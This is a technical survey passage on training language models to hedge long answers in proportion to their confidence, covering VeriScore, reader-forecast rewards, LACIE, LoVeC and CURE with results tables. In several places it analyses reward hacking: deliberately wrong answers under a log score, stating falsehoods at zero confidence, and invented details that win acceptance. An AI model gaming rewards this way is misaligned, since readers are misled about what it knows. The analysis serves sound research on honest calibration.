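The extraction prompt that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for their VeriScore reward and for evaluating long answers gives the clearest instructions on hedged claims. When the text contains words such as "may be" or "could be", the prompt tells the extractor to pull out the underlying fact if documentation or users' reports could back it up, and to leave out pure speculation. So "he may have been born in Paris" becomes a claim that he was born in Paris, and gets the same score as the unhedged version. A hedged guess that nobody has documented is not counted. The reward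 therefore encourages the model to hedge claims it invents, but not to match its hedges to its confidence.

The verifier's prompt for the binary reward doesn't mention hedges. It lists wrong dates and numbers as errors and treats omissions as acceptable. The verifier therefore has to decide whether "probably 1951" contradicts a page that gives 1955. If it finds a contradiction, the hedge has no effect on the reward. Otherwise, adding "probably" to any claim, however unlikely, avoids the penalty for an error.

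The consistency score is also unaffected by hedging. "Yo-Yo Ma was probably born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" both lead to the question of what year he was born, and the 20 sampled answers don't depend on which version the model wrote.

FActScore's human annotators sometimes counted an admission of ignorance against a model. PerplexityAI wrote that the life of Zamfir Arbore "is not well-documented" and that little information about him was available. The annotators labeled this unsupported. If PerplexityAI had declined to write the biography, FActScore would have left that response out of the average.

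VeriScore's extractor omits opinions and hypothetical statements, but the definition of a verifiable claim doesn't make clear whether "he was probably born in 1951" is a statement about Ma's birth or about the writer's opinion. How such a sentence is handled depends on the extractor, so two implementations of the same measure could treat the same hedge differently.

Luo and colleagues teach a model to hedge through demonstrations instead of a reward. They use VeriScore to label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or toning down anything that came from the unreliable steps, and the model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answers. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, but this share doesn't measure whether the toned-down claims express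 the right amount of doubt.

### Why these rewards teach omission

To see what the rewards encourage a model to write, suppose it could make five claims about a person, with chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 of being true, and writes them in that order. Suppose also that the claims are independent and the checker makes no mistakes. The table gives the expected reward for stopping after each claim. "Smoothed precision" is F/(T + 1), the first term in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward.

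| Claims made | Precision | Smoothed precision | F1 with K = 5 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.95** | 0.48 | 0.32 | **0.95** |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.85 | **0.64** | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.59 | **0.66** | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

Plain precision is the average of the claims' chances of being true, so every claim after the first lowers it, even the one with a 90% chance. The all-or-nothing reward is the product of those chances, which falls from 0.95 for one claim to 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048 for all five. Without a KL penalty or some other reason to write more, a model trained with either reward should stop after one claim.

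The scores in the other two columns favor including more claims. A new claim raises smoothed precision if its chance of being true is greater than the current score, so the first three claims are worth including. Adding the detail term with λ = 0.1 doesn't change that. A new claim raises F1 if its chance of being true is greater than half the current score, so the fourth claim is worth including too.

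But all of these rewards only set a threshold for including a claim. The model states claims above the threshold without hedging and omits the rest. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives an example. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original Llama named a founder and gave an exact founding date, both wrong. The trained model stated without a hedge that the hospital dates from 1736, and it left out the founder instead of naming a possible one. Leaving out an invented founder is an improvement, but the same training would also remove a name to which the model assigned a 40% probability, which might be a useful lead for a reader who could look it up.

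Hedging the five claims doesn't change the score if the scorer ignores hedges. The fourth claim still has a 0.4 chance of counting as true with "possibly" in front of it, so under plain precision the model still scores best by omitting it. If the scorer instead discards hedged claims, the model can state the first claim flatly, put "possibly" in front of the other four, and still score 0.95. The reader then gets all five claims, but "possibly" is attached to both a claim that is 90% likely to be true and one that is 20% likely.

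For the model to hedge accurately, a claim that is 40% likely to be true must receive a higher reward when stated with 40% confidence than when stated flatly or left out. The reward that adds a Brier score to correctness has this property for single answers. For long answers, the reward must score either a confidence attached to each claim or the forecasts that a reader makes from the text.

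## Rewarding the forecasts a reader makes from the text

A paragraph with a dozen claims and a dozen hedges has no single confidence to score, so Band and colleagues score a reader's forecast instead. Someone reads the paragraph, later gets a question on the same subject, and uses the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability. A proper scoring rule converts those probabilities into a score, which is the reward for the model that wrote the paragraph.

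In their notation, a user sends a prompt q, the model writes a text z, and the user later faces a question x. The reader is a function f that turns the question and the text into a forecast f(x, z), with a probability for every possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if, for every forecast p and every answer y,

$$\Pr(\text{the true answer is } y \mid f(x,z) = p) = p_y$$

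Among all the cases in which the reader puts 60% on one answer, 25% on a second and 15% on a third, the model passes if the first answer is right 60% of the time, the second 25% and the third 15%. A weaker version of this test, confidence calibration, checks only the answer with the highest probability.

Under this definition, any wording that changes the reader's forecast works as a hedge, including a plain list of alternatives. Calibration also depends on the reader, since people differ in what they take "possible" to mean.

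### From calibrated forecasts to good decisions

The doctor in the earlier example might read a case report that leads her to put 60% on condition A, 25% on B and 15% on C. A drug for A does no harm if the patient has A, but otherwise causes 10 units of harm because the real illness goes untreated. A broader drug has side effects that cause 3 units of harm whatever the patient has. The drug for A has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, so she should choose the broader one. If the report had named A without hedging, she would have given the drug for A expecting no harm, and caused 4 units on average.

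Band and colleagues take two guarantees from a theorem by Zhao and colleagues, both of which hold if the doctor's forecasts are fully calibrated. First, choosing the treatment with the lowest expected harm does at least as well, on average, as any other way of choosing from the same forecasts. Second, her estimates of harm are right on average. If she gave the drug for A to 100 such patients, the total harm would be about 400 units, as she calculated.

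The guarantees are weaker if only the top answer is calibrated. Suppose a third drug does 1 unit of harm in patients with A or B, but 12 in patients with C. On the doctor's forecast, its expected harm is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 12 = 2.65, so she prefers it to the broader drug. Now suppose that 15% of such patients really have B and 25% have C. The 60% for A is still correct, but the third drug's average harm is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, so the broader drug would have been better. Calibrating the top answer protects only decisions like the first one, where she either acts on that answer or accepts a fixed harm by not acting on it. ECE, the measure that Band and colleagues report, tests only the calibration of the top answer.

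A report that gave every patient the overall rates of A, B and C would also satisfy the definition, like Model A, which assigns 60% to everything. The reward therefore has to favor resolution too, as a proper scoring rule does.

### Teaching a model to write for a reader

Following real users until they make a decision would take too long, so Band and colleagues instead used trivia questions with known answers from TriviaQA. They had a language model turn each question into a request for a paragraph, such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is". They then trained Llama 2 7B in two steps.

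The first step, summary distillation, teaches the model to hedge. For each of 10,000 requests, Llama wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2 summarized them in one paragraph, with a confidence for each claim based on how many of the eight contained it. For example, if 90% of a set of samples name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary should give Alt-J a confidence of about 90% and Blur about 5%. Fine-tuning then taught Llama to write such a summary directly.

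Unlike human demonstrations, these summaries fit the model's own knowledge, but their hedges reflect how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are true. *SelfReflect* (2025) proposes a benchmark that tests the faithfulness of such summaries by scoring how well the text predicts the spread of answers the model would give.

The second step, decision-based reinforcement learning, brings in the truth. It needs a reader that is cheap enough to consult throughout training, so Band and colleagues built a surrogate reader from two small models. One lists every answer to the question that the paragraph offers. The other gives each of those answers a probability based on the paragraph. Both learned from Claude's readings of paragraphs on 20,000 further questions, with instructions to ignore background knowledge. The policy then wrote paragraphs for another 40,000 questions, and PPO updated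 it with the reward

$$R = \ln \tilde f(x,z)_y - \lambda\,\Big|\,1 - \sum_{y'} \tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Big|$$

where f̃ is the surrogate's forecast and y is the true answer. The first term is the log score, clipped so that no probability counts as less than 0.0001. The second is necessary because the surrogate rates each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. Without it, a paragraph could earn full marks by expressing certainty about several rival answers at once. Multiplying all the probabilities by a factor Z above 1 raises the log score by ln Z, which is always less than Z − 1, and the penalty takes away λ(Z − 1). Any λ above 1 therefore makes inflation a loss, and Band and colleagues used 5.

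A KL penalty helps keep the policy from exploiting the surrogate's mistakes. Adding a constant of 5 to the reward also reduced reward hacking in the experiments, although it doesn't change which forecast scores best.

One of the trained model's paragraphs is about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. It gives *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5%, and "another book" 5%. The answer is *Treasure Island*, so the log score is ln 0.75 = −0.29. If the surrogate lists only the three titles, their probabilities add up to 0.95 and the penalty subtracts another 0.25. So the reward may slightly discourage a model from assigning probability to answers it hasn't named.

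In the single-answer experiments, training with the log score alone taught models to give wrong answers deliberately. That strategy fails here because the log score depends only on the probability given to the true answer. A paragraph that names no answer gets a log score of −9.2 and loses another 5 points because its probabilities add up to 0. A model that reports being evenly split between two answers averages −0.69, and one that states the correct answer with certainty gets 0. More knowledge therefore earns a higher score without a separate bonus for correct answers.

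### Results on Llama 2 7B

For comparison, Band and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 2 7B with only a factuality reward. Its reward model predicted whether a paragraph contained the correct answer to the TriviaQA question. They tested all the models on new TriviaQA questions and on four tasks absent from training: quiz questions from Jeopardy, school and college science questions from SciQ, expert-written biomedical questions from BioASQ, and biographies of 500 people. Claude 2 acted as the reader except in the last row. For the biographies, Claude 2 split the text into claims, assigned each claim a confidence based on its wording, and checked the claim against Wikipedia.

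| Test | Factuality reward: accuracy | ECE | Distillation only: accuracy | ECE | Distillation + reader reward: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 0.37 | 61.0% | 0.17 | 64.7% | 0.11 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% | 0.36 | 62.5% | 0.16 | 65.7% | 0.09 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 0.44 | 54.9% | 0.31 | 56.9% | 0.21 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 0.62 | 38.5% | 0.39 | 38.9% | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 0.60 | 44.5% | 0.30 | 46.8% | 0.27 |
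| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.40 | 57.4% | 0.16 | 60.1% | 0.12 |

The reader reward cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on every test without reducing accuracy. On TriviaQA, the trained model, which writes only one paragraph per request, also matched a method that needs far more computation, in which Llama writes eight paragraphs for each new request and Claude summarizes them (ECE 0.11). The late-2023 version of GPT-4 was right on 78% of the TriviaQA questions but had an ECE of 0.22. Asking it to state probabilities lowered the ECE only to 0.21, while showing it eight example summaries lowered it to 0.12.

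The ECE gap between Band and colleagues' model and the factuality-trained model is large partly because only the first hedges. The evaluation set the factuality-trained model's confidence to 100%, so its ECE is its error rate. A harder comparison is a model that gives every answer 65% confidence, which is about the accuracy of Band and colleagues' model on TriviaQA. If it matched their model's accuracy on the other tests, its ECE would be about 0.08 on SciQ and 0.26 on BioASQ, both lower than their model's. It would have no resolution, though, and Band and colleagues use reliability diagrams to show that their model has some. On TriviaQA, their model uses a wide range of confidence levels, and accuracy rises with confidence close to the diagonal. On unfamiliar subjects, it still distinguishes levels of confidence, but the levels are much less accurate.

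A hedged paragraph can help a reader even when its top answer is wrong. One test question was about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, and the correct answer is a silencer. The factuality-trained model said, without hedging, that he invented the Maxim machine gun. The model trained with the reader reward gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. Both count as wrong for accuracy, but the second paragraph gives the reader the correct answer as a possibility to check.

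On biographies, distillation alone raised accuracy above that of the factuality-trained model, although it had been less accurate on TriviaQA. Band and colleagues attribute this surprising result to a higher proportion of vaguer claims. In a biography of the drug trafficker Griselda Blanco, for example, the factuality-trained model writes that she was placed on an FBI list in 1985. The model trained with the reader reward writes that she was arrested multiple times and imprisoned, "though I do not know the details". Part of the gain in accuracy therefore reflects vaguer claims rather than better knowledge. This vagueness explains little of the fall in calibration error, though. The final model's ECE on biographies was 0.27 with its hedges and would have been 0.53 if it had stated every claim flatly.

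The human test is weaker evidence than the last row of the table suggests. The crowdworkers had to interpret the paragraphs literally and ignore what they knew. They also saw the correct answer, because they had to report the highest probability the paragraph gave to any answer and whether that answer was right. The test therefore measures whether people extract the same probabilities from a text as Claude does, not what they would believe after reading it. Band and colleagues chose the 15 workers who did best on unambiguous examples, and later dropped five whose readings diverged from Claude's. Even among the remaining workers, the correlation with Claude's readings of confidence was only 0.63 for the final model. The correlation between two workers reading the same paragraph was higher, at 0.89.

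### Rewarding answers that a listener is right to accept

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also trains a model through its effect on an audience, but this audience only accepts or rejects each answer. A speaker model writes ten responses of a sentence or two to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a listener model, Mistral 7B, decides whether to accept each response. The listener is prompted to pretend it knows nothing about the world and to judge only by the phrasing. A program also deletes the answer itself from each response, because the listener otherwise tended to accept answers it would have given itself.

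They rank outcomes by whether the listener accepts the answer and whether the answer is right. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one tie for best, rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. They then train with DPO on about 14,000 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same question.

LACIE's listener accepts an answer when its probability of accepting is above 0.66, the median in the training data. A correct answer whose phrasing leads to a probability of 0.67 therefore counts the same as one whose phrasing leads to 0.99. The log score in Band and colleagues' method treats the two differently, so it trains the model more directly to use graded hedges. LACIE's advantage is that it covers confidence cues other than hedges, such as an authoritative tone or a story about having seen the film being asked about.

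The table shows results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. AUROC and ECE are computed from the listener's probability of accepting an answer, and ECE excludes abstentions. "Correctness" is a model trained with DPO on whether the answers were right, without a listener.

| Model | Training | AUROC | ECE | Abstained | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.8% | 55% |
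| | Correctness | 0.58 | 0.16 | 8.9% | 56% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 25.3% | 45% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 12.9% | 58% |
| | Correctness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 12.2% | 68% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 32.8% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | None | 0.61 | 0.21 | 2.3% | 74% |
| | Correctness | 0.58 | 0.15 | 5.3% | 71% |
| | LACIE | 0.70 | 0.15 | 4.6% | 73% |

LACIE's clearest gain was in separating right answers from wrong ones, where it did best for all three models. But the two base models, which had not been trained as chat assistants, also abstained much more often and were less accurate overall, although no training response was an abstention. The abstentions were fairly well targeted, since the untrained Mistral model was right on 33% of the questions where the trained one abstained, compared with 62% of the rest. Still, a reader loses the right answers to that 33%, which a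 hedge would have preserved.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the models with the same listener they had used in training, so their human test matters more. Five crowdworkers played a trivia game with the model as their teammate, accepting or rejecting answers from Mistral 7B before and after training. The analysis left out questions that the workers could answer themselves. The workers accepted 32 of the untrained model's 42 wrong answers, but only 17 of the trained model's 41. Acceptance of right answers barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37. The workers decided from the text what to believe, which is closer to ordinary reading than Band and colleagues' test. But the samples are small, and some of the rejected responses may have been abstentions, which take no skill to reject.

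The effect carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Truthfulness, as scored by a judge model, rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Truthfulness was 0.39 after training for correctness alone.

The listener's judgments also affect the style of the answers. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor happened, the trained model answered "December", with 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues admit that users may find this tone offputting. The trained model also adds more details, which make its answers sound expert. But the reward checks only the final answer for correctness, so it doesn't penalize an invented detail that helps a right answer get accepted.

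### Readers who already have beliefs

Both teams excluded the reader's own knowledge, either by telling readers to ignore it or by dropping questions that people could already answer. Band and colleagues say they are interested in users who rely strongly on the model. A doctor who has examined the patient differs from these users because the doctor can also draw on what the examination showed.

Suppose the report gives A a 60% chance in 100 cases, and 60 of those patients have A, so the report is calibrated. The doctor suspected A after her own examination in 50 of the cases, and 80% of these patients have it. She doubted it in the other 50, and 40% of them have it. If she follows the report alone, she gives everyone the broader drug, with a loss of 3 units per patient. Giving the first 50 the drug for A instead would reduce their average loss to 0.2 × 10 = 2 units and the overall average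 to 2.5, but she can't learn this from a report that gives A the same 60% chance in every case.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) studies this problem for classifiers that predict one of two outcomes. It proves that decision makers can act rationally and optimally if the classifier's confidence is suitably aligned with their confidence in their own predictions. Multicalibration is a sufficient condition, which here means calibrating the classifier's confidence separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the report would have to give 80% for the first group of patients and 40% for the second.

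*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) studied 703 people playing an online card game with help from a model whose alignment the researchers could adjust. The help was more useful when alignment was higher, and adjusting the model's confidence towards multicalibration improved both alignment and usefulness. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment can let people learn more efficiently how best to use the model's confidence.

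These papers deal with a single probability, but the objection also applies to hedged prose. One could reply that linguistic calibration is always relative to a reader, so developers could train with a surrogate reader that has its own beliefs. That might work for a tool that sees the doctor's notes, but it is much harder for a chatbot, whose readers know different things. Neither Band and colleagues nor Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried training with such a surrogate.

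Band and colleagues also note that many of their model's hedges are percentages, which leave readers little room to disagree about what they mean. Their results therefore provide less evidence about a model that writes "probably". The researchers suggest adapting such phrases to particular groups of users.

### Questions that the training never asks

The reward for each paragraph depends on one question, which the request reveals. If the request is for a paragraph about "the type of creature that a tanager is", the question will be what a tanager is. The paragraph's claims about the bird's diet, song and habitat don't directly affect the reward, however the model hedges them. A reader who wants to know what tanagers eat therefore depends on the model extending its careful hedging from the tested claim to the others.

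The biographies suggest that the improvement in calibration spreads to some extent beyond the tested claim. No single claim is tested in a biography, yet the reader reward still lowered ECE from 0.30 to 0.27. But distillation, which hedges every claim, had already brought most of the improvement, and the remaining error was more than twice that on TriviaQA. Band and colleagues suggest training on questions more representative of real decisions. Asking several questions about each text would also help. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) rewards a long text by the share of a set of questions that a reader model answers correctly from it. This rewards informativeness but not calibration. Giving the reader's forecast on each question a log score, instead of marking its answer right or wrong, would reward both.

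The published results for the full method are for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and seem not to have been repeated on a current model. In the closest later work, Yeh and colleagues rewrite a model's finished answers instead of using reinforcement learning. They tested this on five open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects that estimate with a curve fitted to past answers. An editing model then rewrites the answer with hedges that match the corrected estimate. On the kinds of question used to fit the curve, this cut calibration error by up to 58%, measured with language models as the readers.

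Rewriting doesn't need access to the model's weights, whereas Band and colleagues' training does. But the fitted curve normally keeps the estimates in the same order, so if an answer sounds equally sure about true and false claims, the correction can't separate them. Yeh and colleagues can replace the answer's tone with another signal, such as the agreement between repeated answers, but the correction can then separate true claims from false ones only as well as that signal does. A reward for the reader's forecast can train the model to make this distinction itself.

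## Rewarding a confidence attached to each claim

A developer can also leave out the reader and have the model write a confidence beside each statement. A checker then labels each statement true or false, and a scoring rule compares the label with the confidence. One model trained this way wrote a paragraph about stiff person syndrome, a rare illness. It gave a confidence of 8 out of 10 to its opening description of stiff muscles and painful spasms, and 2 out of 10 to the false statement that the usual treatment is antibiotics.

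### A number after every sentence

That paragraph is an example from *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to end every sentence with a whole number from 0 to 10. Each training prompt is a request for a paragraph about one of several thousand subjects that people had raised with chatbots, and each subject comes with Google results as evidence.

A sentence can mix true and false claims, so the checker rates it from 0 to 10 instead of calling it right or wrong. Let f be the rating and c the stated confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The main part of the reward is the average over all sentences of

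$$f \ln c + (1-f)\ln(1-c)$$

This is the log score with a graded label, and its expected value is highest when c equals the average rating of such sentences. A confidence of 5 can therefore mean either that the sentence is certainly half right or that it has an even chance of being entirely right.

Zhang and colleagues used this reward in an on-policy version, where the model learns from answers it writes during training. They trained the model with GRPO, and a frozen copy of it rated the sentences against the evidence. In the off-policy version, the model wrote all its answers before training and GPT-4o rated them. Each answer then became a DPO pair, two copies with the same sentences but different confidences. The preferred copy used GPT-4o's ratings, and the rejected copy used random wrong numbers.

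In the test below, every model assigned confidences to the same paragraphs. LUQ, an earlier method, samples further answers and measures how well they agree with the original. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches the order of the ratings. The results are for Llama, which was never trained on the biographies.

| Method | Training subjects: Brier | ECE | Rank correlation | Biographies: Brier | ECE | Rank correlation |
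|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's ratings | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

Both versions greatly reduced the calibration error but ranked sentences only slightly better than LUQ did. LUQ's high ECE is not surprising, because its scores measure agreement and nobody had fitted them to the ratings. Calibration improved less consistently for Gemma, whose ECE on descriptions of subjects from PopQA was 0.18 after GRPO, compared with 0.15 for LUQ. Speed is the more practical advantage, since the trained model writes its confidences in the same pass as its answer and took roughly a twentieth of the time LUQ did.

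The model's written confidence still misses some of the information that repeated sampling provides. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the DPO model's confidence with LUQ's sampling-based score, the rank correlation on Llama's biographies rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but the ECE tripled from 0.06 to 0.18.

They also tried rewards based on the squared and the absolute distance between confidence and rating. On the training subjects, the ECE was 0.03 with the log reward, 0.09 with the squared distance and 0.11 with the absolute distance. They think the log reward succeeded partly because it is a proper scoring rule, but so is the squared distance. The log reward's heavier penalty for confident errors seems a better explanation.

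The reward Zhang and colleagues used differs from the formula. Their published code rescales the log score, stretches it to widen the gap between good and bad scores, and adds a bonus of up to 1.5 points for a true sentence. A true sentence at confidence 10 earns 33.1 points, and a false one at confidence 0 earns 31.6. A sentence that is 80% likely to be true, with an honest confidence of 8, averages 29.5. So the model would earn more by writing an obvious falsehood with confidence 0 than by writing a sentence less than about 95% likely to be true and rating it honestly. Tan and colleagues call this kind of exploit confidence reward hacking.

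The model apparently never learned to exploit this. Its paragraphs averaged 134 words before GRPO and 131 after, and their average factuality went from 0.72 to 0.73. Training made only one pass over the data and changed under 1% of the model's parameters, so a longer run could turn out differently.

### Calibrating first, then choosing claims

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) attach a confidence to each claim and also use it to decide what the reader sees. Their system, CURE, has the model reason about the question, list its claims with a confidence for each, and then write an answer from the list. They trained it in three stages, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

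In the first stage, the model learns the format from about 3,000 examples in which another model has corrected the confidences. Claims that VeriScore's evidence supports get a confidence above 0.8, those with inconclusive evidence get about 0.5, and unsupported ones get close to 0. A round of GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.

One demonstration used to build these examples is about the Haymarket Riot of 1886. It gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two strikers the day before the riot, because sources disagree on the number, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. The final answer uses "several". Listing both versions lets the model keep its best guess while using a safer, vaguer claim in the answer.

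The second stage trains the confidences. For each prompt, the model writes four outputs, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected half of a DPO pair. The preferred half is the same output after a larger Llama model has corrected the confidences and the reasoning behind them, without changing the claims.

The third stage uses GRPO to make the claims more accurate. Let z be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The reward for a well-formed output with N claims is

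$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

A claim with probability p of being true adds 1 − ε if it is true and −ε if it is false, so its expected contribution is

$$p(1-\epsilon) - (1-p)\epsilon = p - \epsilon$$

The model therefore gains by including a claim exactly when p is greater than ε, which Liu and Wang set to 0.6. The five claims from the earlier example, whose chances of being true are 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, contribute 0.35, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4 on average, so the best output includes only the first three. Dividing the reward by 1 − ε gives 1 for a true claim and −ε/(1 − ε), or −1.5, for a false one, which is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for whole answers. Unlike the threshold under precision or F1, this one doesn't depend on the other claims in the answer.

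An output that breaks the format or fails the checks for relevance, checkability and consistency scores −1. But a valid output with two false claims and no true ones scores −1.2, so on a very hard question the model could score higher by producing an invalid output.

This reward does not depend on the stated confidences, so Liu and Wang apply it only to the tokens that state the claims. GRPO normally reinforces every token in a high-scoring output. If an output had many true claims and a confidence of 0.99 on each, the update would make those numbers more likely too, even where 0.7 would have been right. Masking the confidence tokens and the reasoning about confidence prevents this direct effect. The confidences can still shift somewhat, because the same network produces the claims and the confidences.

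### Results on four benchmarks

By default, the final answer includes only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8 and shows the confidence beside each one. The table gives results for three of the four benchmarks. FactBench contains questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, and LongFact has open-ended questions that call for detailed answers. The last row gives results for the earlier reward for precision, detail and relevance from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

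| Training | FactBench: accuracy | AUROC | LongFact: accuracy | AUROC | Biographies: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 78.1% | 0.61 | 83.7% | 0.60 | 49.2% | 0.62 |
| After stage 2 | 82.5% | 0.65 | 89.8% | 0.66 | 64.7% | 0.69 |
| After stage 3 | 84.4% | 0.67 | 90.2% | 0.67 | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Earlier factuality reward | 77.1% | – | 79.4% | – | 47.1% | – |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the second stage, although its training pairs don't change any claims. This is probably because better confidences let the 0.8 cutoff remove more of the false claims. If so, much of CURE's lead over the earlier reward comes from omitting claims.

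The fourth benchmark, FactRBench, lists the claims a good answer should contain, so it can measure how much a model leaves out. Liu and Wang report that CURE covers about as many of these claims as the original model does. Raising the cutoff, which requires no retraining, increases accuracy and lowers coverage. Of the values of ε they tried, 0.6 gave the best overall trade-off. Setting ε to 1.0 made the model too cautious, because a true claim then earns 0 and a false one −1, so the model can't gain any reward by making a claim.

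The confidences themselves are less impressive. After the final stage, the Brier score on FactBench was 0.195. If the 84.4% accuracy refers to the same claims, a model that gave every claim a confidence of 84% would have scored better, at about 0.13. On biographies, the original model did better than CURE on every measure of confidence when Liu and Wang derived its confidence from the probabilities of its words. Its ECE was 0.12, against 0.19 for CURE, and its AUROC was 0.69, against 0.68. They attribute this to the original model's low accuracy and uniformly low confidence. That could explain the ECE, but the AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the claims.

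The method also worked on Qwen 3 4B, raising its accuracy on FactBench from 53.2% to 80.4% and its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66. On biographies, however, only 24.6% of the model's claims were true even after training.

### Which claim earned the reward

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment means working out which parts of an output were responsible for its score. GRPO makes this hard for long answers because it applies the same training signal to every token in an answer. Suppose an answer has ten claims and the reward is the average Brier score. Stating 90% for a claim that is 60% likely to be true lowers the expected reward by 0.3²/10 = 0.009. If a claim stated at 90% is false rather than true, the reward falls by (0.81 − 0.01)/10 = 0.08, nearly nine times as much. Differences in reward between sampled answers therefore mostly reflect which claims the answers happened to make.

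Liu and Wang found that these differences swamped the training signal, although they should average out over enough samples. When they used GRPO with the Brier score for the second stage, the AUROC on FactBench was 0.60, no better than before. They also tried one GRPO stage for both accuracy and calibration. Accuracy reached 83.9%, close to CURE's 84.4%, but the AUROC was only 0.62, and in one such run about 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9. Its Brier score was 0.188, slightly better than CURE's 0.195. So the evidence for separate stages is that they produce confidences that better rank correct claims above incorrect ones.

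The combined reward also had a design problem. For each claim it gave

$$z + 1 - (z-p)^2 - \epsilon$$

where p is now the stated confidence. If the model is honest, the expected value is 1 − ε + p², or 0.4 + p² with ε at 0.6. This is positive for every claim, so even a certain falsehood at confidence 0 adds 0.4 points. The extra 1 removes the threshold that ε was supposed to set. Without it, the expected value would be p² − 0.6, and only claims at least 77% likely to be true would be worth including. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a better-designed combined reward.

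*LoVeC* is also evidence that GRPO can calibrate individual statements, since it cut the ECE on the training subjects from 0.15 to 0.03. It differs from Liu and Wang's system in too many ways to say why the results differ. One possible reason is that the text in *LoVeC* stayed about as accurate as before, while true claims became increasingly common in Liu and Wang's combined training, which made high confidence less risky.

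DPO avoids the problem because both halves of a pair contain the same claims and differ only in how they express confidence. But these pairs don't act as a proper scoring rule. Suppose the checker gives 60% of sentences of a certain kind a 10 and the rest a 0. A confidence of 6 would be right, but it never appears in the preferred half of a *LoVeC* pair, while 10 appears there more often than any other number. With enough training, the model should learn to write 10. CURE's second stage has a similar bias, because it corrects confidences after the checker has given its verdict. This may be why CURE's Brier score on FactBench worsened from 0.200 to 0.214 in that stage, while its AUROC improved. *LoVeC*'s DPO model was still well calibrated, perhaps because GPT-4o gave many ratings in the middle of the scale.

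Another remedy would be to keep GRPO but reward each confidence only for its own claim. Neither paper reports trying this. It would suit the confidences, since the score for one claim's confidence doesn't depend on the others. Scoring the claims separately is harder, because one mistake can lead to more. If a biography begins with the wrong profession, it may go on to list invented performances and awards. Separate scores would penalize the first error only for itself, although it caused the rest. Scoring the whole answer counts those later errors too, but also penalizes the true claims.

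### When claims depend on one another

Liu and Wang require claims that someone can verify independently, meaning that each claim makes sense on its own. The truth of one claim can still depend on the truth of the others. Suppose a model writes ten claims about a person but is only 70% sure it has the right person of that name. The claims are all true if it has the right person and all false if it doesn't. A confidence of 70% on each claim is then perfectly calibrated and earns the best available score. But a reader who treats the claims as independent will think it practically impossible that all ten are false, when the chance is 30%. A single warning that this may be a different person would help the reader more than ten numbers, but no reward for separate claims encourages the model to write one.

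The sum of (z − ε) also ignores how claims are related. This doesn't affect the rule of including claims above ε, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related. But a claim implied by another still gets its own reward. "Born in Paris" and "born in France" are worth up to 0.4 points each, although the second adds no information. The relevance check may catch some of this padding, but not implied claims that are relevant.

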